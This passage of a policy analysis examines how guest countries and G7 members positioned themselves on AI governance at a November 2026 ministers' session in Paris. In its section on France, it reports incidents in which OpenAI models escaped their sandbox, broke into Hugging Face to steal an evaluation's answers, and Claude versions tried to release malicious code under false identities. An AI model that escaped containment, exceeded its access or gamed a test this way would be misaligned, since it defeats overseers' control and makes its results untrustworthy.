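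Those aims are modest, in line with the powers of the two bodies. The panel can report the evidence to governments and the Dialogue can bring them together to discuss it, but neither can set a safety standard, inspect a laboratory or order a company to report an incident. Abdelatty welcomed the creation of both. The summary of his speech mentions no findings by the panel or results from Geneva.

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Such oversight would go well beyond what the panel and the Dialogue do. Only member states can act on the call, however, and Guterres' term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will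 have to do nearly all of the persuading.

### Universal rules or smaller groups

Abdelatty and Guterres both want rules that cover every country. The strongest figures for their side come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in which a UN advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them, and that only the seven G7 members took part in all. The first figure matters more, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own and so no other country could have taken part in all seven.

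The argument for universality is also practical. If only some countries adopt a standard, developers can work in the others, and a warning system with gaps leaves some affected networks unprotected. Countries are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write, although this is hard to measure.

The Venezuelan writer and former trade minister Moisés Naím made the classic case for smaller groups in *Minilateralism* (2009). He argued that negotiations among nearly 200 countries had mostly stopped producing agreements, and proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. He thought about twenty would be enough for trade and for climate change. He answered the complaint that this is undemocratic by arguing that a small agreement can later admit more members, while a failed universal negotiation helps nobody.

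Mark Carney took a similar route in practice when his government raised Canada's proposed board with the G7 first. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, is somewhere in between, because he began with a coalition but it needs the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, to succeed. أبو العز (2026), in *22 دولة تدعو لإبقاء الذكاء الاصطناعى تحت السيطرة البشرية*, reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control on the margins of the General Assembly in September. Stubb proposed an international institution to oversee the technology and hoped that both powers would support it.

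The American government has objected to UN governance on different grounds. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He was defending national freedom of action. The United States could raise the same objection to a small group with real powers over American companies.

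The record of 2025 and 2026 gives less support than one would expect to the idea that small groups move faster. The UN went from a resolution to an appointed panel in about six months, and planned its first Dialogue for less than a year after the resolution. Between May and October the G7's digital ministers got no further than planned talks and a possible new group. A small coalition can publish a text quickly, as the signatories of the Paris Call did on the day of the session. But both the UN and the G7 have moved fastest when they created forums or made voluntary promises. The UN can be very slow to make progress on binding limits, as the long talks on autonomous weapons show.

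Naím's test also raises a problem for the G7, because the smallest group that could make a large difference to frontier AI would have to include the United States and China, and China is not a member. An agreement between those two could achieve more on safety than one among the other 191 UN members, but it would do nothing to provide the participation that Abdelatty asked for. Sharing warnings and deciding who gets access to the models would still require wider groups.

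Egypt is working through both the UN and the G7. Abdelatty praised the UN at a G7 meeting, and Middle East AI News lists the G7's Hiroshima process among the sources for Egypt's own framework. This makes sense for a country that wants both a vote on the rules and access to American models. The UN can offer the vote, but access depends on the US government and a few companies, and Egypt was more likely to find American officials willing to discuss it in Paris than at the UN.

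## Saudi Arabia: what Prince Faisal bin Farhan's participation shows

Saudi Arabia did not publish any remarks by its foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, at the AI session, although Egypt's foreign ministry published a summary of its own minister's speech. The Saudi Press Agency reported that Prince Faisal took part, and it listed the three themes of the discussion. Newspapers carried the agency's text in Arabic and English with small changes. Evidence of Saudi Arabia's position on AI therefore has to come from other occasions.

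### The readout in Arabic and English

Al Watan, a Saudi daily, printed the readout in Arabic. It uses *al-namadhij al-mutaqaddima*, meaning "advanced models", where Arab News has "frontier AI models" in English. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi FM Attends G7 Meeting in Paris* (2026) also translates the phrase as "advanced". A translator may have supplied the word "frontier", which weakens the evidence that the ministers focused on the few most capable models. They may well have done so anyway, since the G7's digital ministers had discussed those models three weeks earlier.

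The last paragraph of the Arabic text presents Saudi Arabia's visit to Paris as part of the kingdom's active diplomacy and its wish to consult partners about political, security and economic challenges in the region and the world. It does not mention AI, even though the article is about a session on AI.

The agency often leaves out what the minister said. Its report on the March session, which Riyadh Daily published as *Foreign Minister Participates in G7 Foreign Ministers' Session on Cross-Cutting Threats*, also only lists topics. Okaz published a similar account of a session on maritime security at Niagara in November 2025.

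There was an exception in November 2024, when the G7 foreign ministers met Arab counterparts in Italy. The agency reported that Prince Faisal had highlighted the crises in Gaza and Lebanon in his address, according to Arab News' *Saudi FM pushes for regional stability at G7-Arab foreign ministers meeting* (2024). So Saudi Arabia publicises his remarks when it wants its view known. The readout doesn't show whether he spoke about AI in Paris and his ministry saw no benefit in publishing his remarks, or whether he mostly listened.

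The agency's account also names nobody who accompanied him, whereas the Niagara account named the Saudi ambassador to Canada. When Prince Faisal represented the crown prince at the opening of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the delegation included Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the national AI authority, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince*. If Alghamdi had come to the November session, the agency would probably have mentioned him. Prince Faisal therefore probably attended with diplomats, though a single omission is weak evidence.

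### The side meetings

Prince Faisal met at least four other ministers on the day of the session. Arab News reported that he and Germany's Johann Wadephul discussed regional developments, diplomacy and the safety of shipping. A headline in Al-Yaum, another Saudi newspaper, described his talks with Wadephul and South Korea's Cho Hyun as a review of "relations and developments".

The South Korean meeting came closest to discussing AI. Prokerala's *Top diplomats of South Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026), citing the South Korean foreign ministry, reports that the two ministers agreed to expand cooperation in nuclear energy, "cutting-edge technologies" and the defence industry. The ministry did not say that "cutting-edge technologies" included AI, but it easily could, since South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. The ministers also agreed that restoring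 free navigation in the Strait of Hormuz was important, and Cho expressed sympathy over attacks on Saudi Arabia by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen.

Less is known about the talks with the French and British ministers. When Prince Faisal met Jean-Noël Barrot in March, they discussed the Iran war and France's readiness to help keep the strait open, according to the French Foreign Ministry. He also met his British, Italian, German and Canadian counterparts and the EU's Kaja Kallas around that meeting, and Arab News' *Saudi foreign minister meets Western counterparts on sidelines of G7 talks* (2026) describes the focus as regional security. France and Saudi Arabia had new AI agreements by November, so Prince Faisal and Barrot could have discussed AI then, but there is no evidence that they did.

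On Tuesday 10 November, Prince Faisal met Qatar and the E4, a group of European powers that includes Germany, to discuss the Middle East and the Houthi attacks, as Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in meeting with Qatar and European nations* (2026) reported. On the day of the AI session, Al Watan also reported an attempted Houthi attack on an office building of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and strikes by the Saudi-led coalition on missile factories in Yemen.

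### Data centres and American chips

Saudi Arabia's main asset in a discussion of AI risk is its ability to host computing power. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips working together, and need many more to serve users. A government that hosts those chips can inspect the data centre or cut off its electricity, even if nobody in the country designed the model.

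In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it aimed to have 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. The American chip designer Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years using Nvidia chips, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. These plans are little evidence of how much capacity Humain had running by November 2026.

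The plans depend on American export licences, which companies need to send the most advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. American officials have worried that China could obtain these chips or gain remote access to them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The department gave the same allowance to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

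If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 35,000 chips Washington had allowed would draw roughly 70 megawatts, less than 4% of Humain's 2030 target. Washington may have approved more since then, but most of the Saudi plan depended on permission Humain did not yet have.

The licence conditions are also more binding than anything the G7's digital ministers agreed in 2026. A company that breaks the terms of a chip licence could lose its supply of chips, while one that ignores a voluntary reporting framework risks some embarrassment. American export rules are therefore probably the most effective international rules on AI for a Saudi data centre. Saudi Arabia can try to negotiate these rules, but the United States sets them.

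Humain could have enough licensed chips to fill a data center and still be unable to offer its customers the best American models, because access to models is a separate problem. It is not known whether any G7 leader thought of Saudi Arabia as a possible "trusted partner" in June.

Cooperation with France gives the kingdom another source of expertise. It covers large language models, research, robotics and data governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi-French AI ties deepen as Kingdom scales up digital economy* (2026). On 24 August, during the crown prince's visit to Paris, the two countries signed agreements in several fields, including AI and defence (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia, France sign agreements spanning defense, AI and investment*, 2026). According to the Saudi Ministry of Investment, public bodies and companies from both countries announced 21 agreements and memoranda at a meeting,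 with AI as one of eight fields. A memorandum can be little more than a promise to keep talking, so the total is a poor guide to how much money is involved. French partners also cannot replace Nvidia's chips.

### Saudi positions stated elsewhere

Saudi officials had taken positions on international AI policy before November, but those positions are not evidence of what Prince Faisal said in the session.

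The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), created in 2019, is the national body for AI. The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, often leads on the subject abroad. His ministry, MCIT, announced in *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) that he would head the Saudi delegation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with SDAIA's president as a member.

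On the first day of that meeting, the news site أخبار 24 reported from Geneva that Saudi Arabia had called for a global partnership to close gaps in AI and stressed the need to include all countries. A year earlier, Alswaha's ministry, MCIT, had already described his visit to Switzerland as a way to strengthen the kingdom's role in promoting "inclusivity" (*Communications Minister Meets with International Leaders to Advance Saudi Role*, 2025). He has also discussed AI partnerships with ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados, according to MCIT.

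Saudi Arabia's position sounds much like Egypt's, but the two countries have different interests. Both want a share of a technology that others control. Saudi Arabia also hopes to sell computing power to countries that cannot afford their own, so closing the gap would bring it customers. A call for inclusion does not settle whether developers should have to report incidents or whether governments should test models before release.

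Saudi Arabia made its clearest commitment on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Brazil, South Korea and Ukraine also signed it, so four of the five guests in Paris, all but Egypt, had already accepted that premise. The declaration did not bind its signatories to any particular safeguard.

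### Why France invited Saudi Arabia

One explanation for the invitation is that a country planning to host so much computing power belongs in talks about AI risk. If Saudi data centres come to run frontier models, the G7 would want to know who was renting the chips and to hear from the operators when something went wrong. The war strengthens this case, because a large data centre is a fixed target with heavy power connections, and both Iran and the Houthis attacked Saudi territory in 2026. An outage there could affect users in many countries. This argument would suit a session on AI and international security, but no participant is known to have made it.

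The other explanation is that France wanted Prince Faisal in Paris to discuss the Middle East. The German Federal Foreign Office's preview supports this by linking his attendance to that subject. The Saudi ministry's announcement had a similar emphasis. According to Arab News' *Saudi foreign minister arrives in Paris for G7 talks* (2026), it described a meeting about international crises, security and humanitarian problems, and listed AI security last, after food security and nutrition.

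Earlier meetings support this reading, since Saudi Arabia was already a regular guest before the foreign ministers added AI to their agenda. Even in August, when France and Saudi Arabia were signing AI agreements, their leaders' joint statement emphasized Iran, Hormuz and Palestinian statehood, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, France call for Iran diplomacy, reaffirm support for Palestinian state* (2026).

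The United Arab Emirates is not on the German list, which also suggests that France did not choose its Gulf guest for computing power. In May 2025 the Emirates announced plans with the United States for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than twice Humain's target for 2030, so they would have been the more obvious choice on that basis.

The evidence therefore suggests that France invited Prince Faisal mainly because of the Middle East, although it has not published its reasons and may also have had Saudi computing plans in mind. Those plans better explain why France would want him to stay for the AI session once he was in Paris.

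## South Korea, Brazil and Ukraine

Korean, Brazilian and Ukrainian news reports on the Paris meeting do not quote any of the three countries' foreign ministers on AI. This is only weak evidence that the ministers said nothing, since a ministry can publish remarks that no reporter picks up. The reports are better evidence of who attended, making it more likely that Brazil's minister was at the AI session and less likely that Ukraine's was. The three governments have stated their positions on AI on other occasions, mostly through their presidents rather than their foreign ministers.

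### Cho Hyun in Paris and Lee Jae Myung at Évian

South Korea's foreign ministry had named AI and the Middle East as main topics before Cho Hyun left for Paris. Its spokesperson, Park Doo-soon, said that taking part was "aimed at strengthening our partnership with G7 members" and at improving South Korea's standing as a responsible country, according to The Korea Herald. Neither aim involves a particular policy on AI. Cho and the French minister agreed to expand cooperation in high-tech industries, and Cho asked France to keep supporting Korean companies that do business in Europe, the newspaper reported.

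President Lee Jae Myung had been much more specific at Évian. On 16 June, the day before the leaders' lunch on AI, he spoke at a session on development partnerships with the G7 and its guests. *李 "AI 발전 결과, 모든 세계가 공유하는 게 중요"* (문, 2026) gives the fullest account. Lee said AI offered countries a new way to grow, but many developing countries could not get enough access to it. He argued that richer countries should help them so that a gap in technology did not become a gap in growth. He called his goal a "global AI basic society", in which everyone benefits from AI.

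Lee proposed sharing the "fruits" of advances in AI, in the English version that Audouin (2026), in *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*, published on the South Korean government's website. This could mean several things:

- giving away a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy
- subsidising access to a model that stays on its developer's computers
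- supplying finished products, such as software that helps a clinic read X-rays

These options carry different risks. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A developer that only sells access can still cut off a customer who tries to build a weapon, but a government can also order it to cut off all its other customers, as Washington did in June.

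Lee seems to have seen that sharing could conflict with safety. On 17 June he told the heads of AI companies that "sharing" and "safety" were the two main tasks the world had to tackle together, according to *G7 참석 李대통령, 글로벌 AI기업과 업무오찬* (김, 2026). His remark leaves open which models are too dangerous to share and who decides.

He was clearer about money. With aid budgets shrinking, he wanted to use public money to encourage private investors to provide much of the funding, alongside developing countries' own resources. His example was KOICA, South Korea's aid agency, which over five years had supported 12 Indonesian start-ups in farming, energy and the environment, and had used $1 million in grants to attract $50 million of private investment.

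That is $50 of investment for every dollar of aid, but some of those investors might have come without the grants, and an aid agency naturally picks its best case for a president's speech. The start-ups were also not described as AI companies. Private money is likely to go first to countries with reliable electricity and customers who can pay, so Lee's approach might do least for the countries furthest behind.

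South Korea followed up in July, when three ministries, including the foreign ministry, briefed diplomats from about 60 countries on a planned "Global AI Hub", which would use AI on shared problems such as climate change, health and food, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*. The plan gives Lee's proposal a practical form. It could also help South Korean companies find foreign customers, though that would not necessarily make it less useful to the countries that join.

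Lee had also dealt with AI as a security issue when he chaired the UN Security Council debate in September 2025, at which the American official Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI. If Cho spoke about international security in Paris, he could have drawn on his president's statements.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's parliament passed a general law on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres and training, but it also places duties on companies.

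The broadest duty is transparency. A company must tell people in advance when a product or service uses generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. It must label the output, and it must make clear when realistic images, sound or video are artificial.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields the law lists, including medical care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants, for example, may need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, protection for users and a person to supervise the system. The bank also has to keep records of what it has done.

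For the most powerful models, the law relies partly on the amount of computation used in training. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without interruption, would take about 116 days to reach it. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so the same cluster would take longer.

Developers of models covered by this rule must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Besides the amount of computation, the rule has conditions on how advanced and risky a model must be to be covered. When the law took effect, the ministry indicated that no model yet met all the conditions. Developers had released much stronger models by November, so that may have changed.

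This threshold is easy to check if the developer is honest about its training, but it only roughly indicates danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a 2026 model below the threshold may be more capable than a 2025 model above it.

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for any company that can afford to train a frontier model, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can also investigate companies and order them to correct violations, which may matter more to those that want to keep selling in South Korea. The law covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

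Despite these weaknesses, the law goes further than the G7's texts of 2026. The G7's digital ministers planned to discuss how to compare risk assessments, while South Korea already had a legal basis for collecting them. South Korea therefore had something practical to offer the other governments in Paris. However, the law exempts AI used only for national defence or security, so it has little bearing on the military side of the session's first theme.

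### Mauro Vieira's programme

Sputnik Brasil's *Brasil marca presença em reunião do G7 sobre Oriente Médio* (2026) cites Itamaraty, Brazil's foreign ministry, as saying that Mauro Vieira's agenda in Paris included AI, global governance and stability in the Middle East. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state and is a poor source on the G7, but this list is plausible because it matches the subjects that Germany announced.

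The evidence that Vieira attended the meeting in person is better. He and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke briefly at the end of a session on the Middle East, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Vieira e Rubio têm breve conversa no G7* (2026), which cites a columnist at the major newspaper O Globo. Vieira also went to a private dinner for the ministers at the Eiffel Tower, but Rubio did not.

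Vieira probably attended the AI session as well, since he was in Paris, took part in at least one other session, and his ministry reportedly had AI on his agenda. Nobody has reported what he said there about AI or global governance.

Brazilian reporters were more interested in Vieira's relations with Rubio and, unsurprisingly, gave AI little attention. Tensions had grown after President Trump commented on Brazil's elections. Correio do Povo's *Reunião do G7 acaba sem encontro bilateral entre Rubio e Vieira* (2026) led with the news that the two men had not held a formal meeting. They agreed to arrange a conversation before the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

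### What Brazil signed at Évian

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva went to Évian in June to press for development aid and a new form of global governance, according to Correio do Povo's *Lula vai cobrar ajuda ao desenvolvimento e nova governança global*. It was his tenth G7 summit as a guest. Levorato (2026) reports in *G7 encerra cúpula com adesão parcial do Brasil* that Brazil signed three of the summit's eight thematic texts.

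| Évian text | Partner countries that supported it | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of minors online | Brazil among them | Joined |
| Balanced growth, with a paragraph on frontier AI | Egypt, Kenya, South Korea | Declined |
| Critical minerals | Australia | Declined |

In its text on minors, the G7 asks technology companies to develop tools that make their services safe for users' ages, as Jornal de Brasília reported in *G7 pede que empresas de tecnologia criem ferramentas para proteger menores online* (2026). Brazil had passed a law on protecting children online in 2025, so its government already wanted most of what was in the declaration.

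Brazil's objection to the minerals text is the best documented. G7 members wanted to reduce their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to less than 60% by 2030, and they planned an alliance for producing critical minerals. Brazil has large reserves of rare earths, but its government thought the text was an attempt to build a Western coalition and treated producers mainly as sources of raw materials. It wanted the text to recognise producers' right to process their minerals at home and earn more from them.

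Levorato attributes Brazil's refusals in general to differences over economic, health, geopolitical and development policy. The growth text deals mostly with imbalances in the world economy, including the need for countries with persistent external surpluses to increase demand at home. Nothing suggests that Brazil rejected it because of the paragraph on AI, but Brazil therefore did not endorse the leaders' wording on frontier models, which Egypt and South Korea did endorse.

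Brazil's complaint about minerals resembles a common complaint about AI, that a country can supply the industry with data, electricity or minerals while companies elsewhere earn most of the profit. It is not known whether Vieira made that comparison in Paris.

### Where Brazil wants AI rules made

Brazil wants international rules on AI to be made mainly at the United Nations. President Lula said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that no other forum could replace the UN's universality. He also warned that a few companies and countries could dominate others if they controlled the algorithms and digital infrastructure. In July 2025, Brazil had hosted the Rio de Janeiro summit of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders took a similar position in their statement, which put the UN at the centre of global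 AI governance.

As a guest at Évian, Brazil could sign a G7 text or decline it, but it had no vote on the final wording. In the UN General Assembly, it has the same vote as the United States and can gather support from other developing countries, so a government in its position might prefer the UN.

But an equal vote gives Brazil no power over American developers, and if Brazil waited for universal agreement before accepting any rules, it might have no rules for years.

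In practice Brazil already works with groups much smaller than the UN. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and joined the G7's text on minors. In New Delhi, Lula treated smaller initiatives as useful additions to the UN. Brazil seems willing to cooperate in small groups on particular problems, provided that those groups do not claim to set the rules for everybody. That would leave room, for example, for an arrangement with the G7 to share warnings about dangerous AI incidents.

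### Whether Andrii Sybiha joined the AI session

France invited Ukraine and the other four guests to "individual sessions" of the meeting, according to BlackSeaNews' *G7 10 листопада в Парижі проведе окреме засідання щодо України*, which carries a report from the newspaper European Pravda. A French official told the newspaper that the last session, late on the morning of Tuesday 10 November, would deal with support for Ukraine and that Ukraine's foreign minister would attend. The official did not mention him attending any other session.

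Ukraine's own announcements also concern Tuesday 10 November. On Monday, the day of the AI session, the foreign ministry said that Andrii Sybiha would meet the G7 ministers the next day. According to BlackSeaNews, the ministry listed the subjects as air defence, pressure on Russia, steps towards peace, food security and freedom of navigation in the Black Sea, and did not mention AI.

The strongest clue to whether Sybiha attended the AI session is the ministry's account of his talks with Jean-Noël Barrot. 24 Kanal's *ППО, енергетика та санкції* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the ministry described those talks as the *beginning* of Ukraine's participation in the ministers' meeting. The site published the report at 10:12 a.m. on Tuesday, or 9:12 a.m. in Paris if it used Kyiv time. Sybiha could have attended Monday's AI session as part of the meeting if he and Barrot met early that day,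 but not if they met on Tuesday morning.

Some evidence supports the other side. 24 Kanal's *Захист енергетики перед зимою* (2026) reported on Monday that the two-day meeting had started with Sybiha taking part, but it listed him in the programme only for Tuesday. One of its subheadings mentioned the risks of AI, but the text below it covered his bilateral meetings and the repair of the Chornobyl shelter.

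Sybiha therefore probably joined only the talks on the war. In March, France included every guest in the session on cross-cutting threats, which suggests that he attended the AI session too, but the Ukrainian reports are more direct evidence. A deputy or an ambassador could have taken Ukraine's seat on Monday, though there is no report of this.

On Tuesday the ministers discussed practical steps towards a just peace, stronger defences and more sanctions on Russia, according to 24 Kanal. Drones would have been a natural subject there, but any remarks about the AI in them would belong to the talks on Ukraine, not the AI session.

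### Ukraine on AI in warfare

Ukraine uses AI in combat. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world needed rules for AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He warned of drones that would attack people and infrastructure with no human involved.

In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system through which allies could train AI models on Ukrainian combat data. The government opened access in March. The data included millions of images from combat flights, in which people had marked objects such as vehicles so that software could learn to recognise them. Allies cannot easily produce such data on a training ground, because real enemies hide, move and jam radio signals.

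Jamming is one of the main reasons for putting AI in a drone. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio and loses control if the enemy blocks the signal. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the connection still works, and software tracks it for the last part of the flight. The pilot has chosen the target but may no longer be able to call off the attack if a civilian appears.

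A more autonomous drone could search an area and choose a target without human approval. Rules that require "human control" might allow terminal guidance but forbid the more autonomous drone, or might restrict both, depending on when a person has to be in control. A strict rule could make many of Ukraine's drones useless wherever Russia jams the signal, but a loose one would give Russia more freedom as well.

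Ukraine and South Korea were among the 35 countries, out of 85 attending, that endorsed the final text of a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States and China did not endorse it. The countries that did affirmed that humans remain responsible for the use of AI weapons, and called for clear chains of command, testing, risk assessment and training. The text is not binding, and each government keeps considerable freedom to decide what counts as adequate testing.

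Those principles are compatible with most of what Ukraine is doing. They would not stop it from developing autonomous drones, and Russia has no obligation to follow them. A treaty could go further, but The Science Diplomat reported in November that Russia had also resisted binding rules in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Ukraine has reason to reject limits that Russia refuses, even though it would benefit greatly if both sides kept to them.

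### Different hopes for coordination

South Korea is the most flexible of the three about where countries should cooperate. It supported the G7's growth statement, chaired a debate at the UN and has invited other governments to work with it directly. It exports AI hardware and regulates models, so it would probably gain from common tests that companies could take once for several markets. Brazil cares much more about who writes the rules. It could accept the same tests but still object if the G7 presented them to the rest of the world as finished.

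Ukraine wants coordination partly to keep an advantage. It gives combat data to its allies so that they can build better weapons together, and it has strong reason to keep both the data and the resulting models away from Russia. That aim is hard to reconcile with Lee's wish to share the results of AI with all countries, at least where a model has military uses. It also fits poorly with Brazil's preference for the UN, where Russia would help negotiate the rules.

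The three governments could more easily agree to warn one another about flaws in software they all use. But Ukraine might want to delay a warning if its forces were using the flaw against Russia, and a G7 country with a capable intelligence service could be tempted to do the same.

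## What the G7 members and the European Union said

On 10 November, the day after the AI session, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that the G7 had discussed AI and that the subject needed a new form of coordination involving foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. As host, Barrot was well placed to describe the meeting, but his remark is mainly evidence of what France wanted, and the other ministers may not have agreed.

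Barrot may have meant the high-level group that the digital ministers considered in October, or a looser arrangement, such as a contact in each foreign ministry whom the others could call about a dangerous model. Either would give his own ministry more influence over a subject that digital and finance ministries had mostly handled.

### Why France involved foreign ministers

Ten days before the session, Barrot published *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article in the journal Le Grand Continent that explains why he considers AI a matter of peace and security. The article concerns a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, which France called while it held the Council's presidency, so it is not a record of what he told the G7.

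He began with two sets of accidents from the summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share models and data, and stole the answers to an exercise they had been given. In the other case, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which also should not have had internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

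Such a break-in can happen without anyone ordering it. Developers train and test models by giving them tasks and scoring the results, and a model can sometimes get a better score by finding the answers than by doing the work. If it is also good at finding software flaws, it may try to get past the barrier around the test to reach those answers.

Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set and that this makes them a real threat. He added that France knew only about the incidents someone had told it about, and that it would be naive to assume there were no others.

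Accidents like these could also cause trouble between governments. Investigators who find malicious code in a power company's network usually ask which state or criminal group put it there. If a model put it there during a test, only the developer may be able to explain quickly what happened, and the developer is often in another country. A foreign ministry could then get the facts from the other government before its own government blames the wrong culprit. This gives foreign ministers something specific to do, which makes it a stronger reason to involve them than the general point that AI affects the balance of power.

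Barrot also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better, and that the accidents happened anyway. He called the Security Council meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible".

The accidents are good evidence that voluntary promises are not enough. They are weaker evidence that the rules must be international, because both companies are American and the US government could order them to contain their tests better without waiting for other countries. Barrot's case for international rules depends on whether other countries can rely on Washington to do that, and to tell them when a test goes wrong.

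Sam Altman of OpenAI attended the UN Security Council meeting in New York, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined remotely. It was the first time the Council had called in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. France had reasons to take AI to the G7 as well. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them, so France cannot use it to regulate American companies against the US government's wishes. In the G7, France could talk to the Americans without Russia and China in the room.

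President Emmanuel Macron had taken a similar position at the end of the Évian summit in June, when he called for better regulation of AI and warned against "non-cooperation between democracies", according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026). Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* that on 14 October he devoted an entire defence council to AI, giving the subject the same status as nuclear matters and space. At a defence council, the president settles security policy with senior ministers and military chiefs.

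Loupia also reported that companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity law that France's National Assembly had not yet debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. Other governments could reasonably ask why France wants new international commitments when it is so late in meeting an existing one.

### Marco Rubio's position before the session

A press photograph in Boursorama's *Au G7 à Paris, le ton se veut conciliant* (2026) shows Barrot welcoming the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to a G7 meeting in Paris on 9 November, along with Ed Miliband of the United Kingdom, Antonio Tajani of Italy and the Brazilian, South Korean and Saudi ministers. The last three were guests, which makes it more likely that Rubio, Miliband and Tajani attended the AI session themselves. It doesn't prove that they did, because at least one guest also joined talks on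 the Middle East.

When Rubio left for France on 8 November, he wrote on X that the United States would press its partners for "greater burden sharing" in dealing with global crises. The post did not mention AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'Global Security Demands Decisive Action'* (2026).

Rubio posted again after landing on Monday, writing that the talks would focus on real accountability at the United Nations and on promoting an innovation-first approach to secure the future of superintelligence. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, published a translation at 9:16 a.m. Paris time, probably several hours before the AI session. The post is good evidence of what he planned to argue, though he may have said something different at the session.

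"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. President Trump had suggested using the word for the new stage AI development has reached, according to RIA Novosti. An American official who uses it may therefore mean much the same models that other G7 governments call "frontier" or "advanced".

Rubio's two aims may have been unrelated, since accountability at the UN could easily refer to its budget or staff. But they fit White House adviser Michael Kratsios's objection to centralised international control of AI. Rubio was unlikely to welcome Barrot's idea that the Council had begun an irreversible move towards regulation.

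A month earlier Rubio had put more emphasis on the dangers. When a reporter at a press conference in Athens asked about the government's responsibility to stop AI laboratories from building systems that could threaten humanity, Rubio replied that the administration had set up a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, a former head of the US stock market regulator. The group would examine possible regulation and safeguards, and ways to get the most economic and strategic benefit from the technology, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).

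Rubio explained this approach by saying that policymakers had to understand AI's advantages and disadvantages before deciding how much to regulate it, and had to work quickly because the technology was advancing fast. He wanted to harness AI in a way that served American interests, and to "mitigate or prevent the dangers of it". He also said Washington intended to work closely with allies.

The two statements are compatible. In Athens Rubio was answering a question about danger, while on X he could choose what to emphasize, so the post is better evidence of his priorities in Paris. The Athens answer contains more information about how the American government planned to reach a decision. If the task force had not finished by November, Rubio would have had little authority to accept common rules in Paris, even if he had liked them.

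### What reporters expected from the Americans

Press previews treated American AI policy as uncertain and gave few details of it. Matthew Lee (2026), who covers diplomacy for the Associated Press (AP), listed AI, energy and the two wars among the main topics in *Rubio will discuss Iran, Ukraine, AI and more with G7 allies*. He wrote that many allies would be eager to hear what Trump planned to do about each. He quoted Rubio on the American elections, Ukraine, Iran and the International Criminal Court, but not on AI.

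In a later version of the story, *G7 talks in Paris to focus on unresolved global crises* (2026), AP expected Rubio to face questions about whether the administration would shift its position on AI. The Republicans had just lost control of Congress, but AP saw little sign that the result would affect Trump's strategy.

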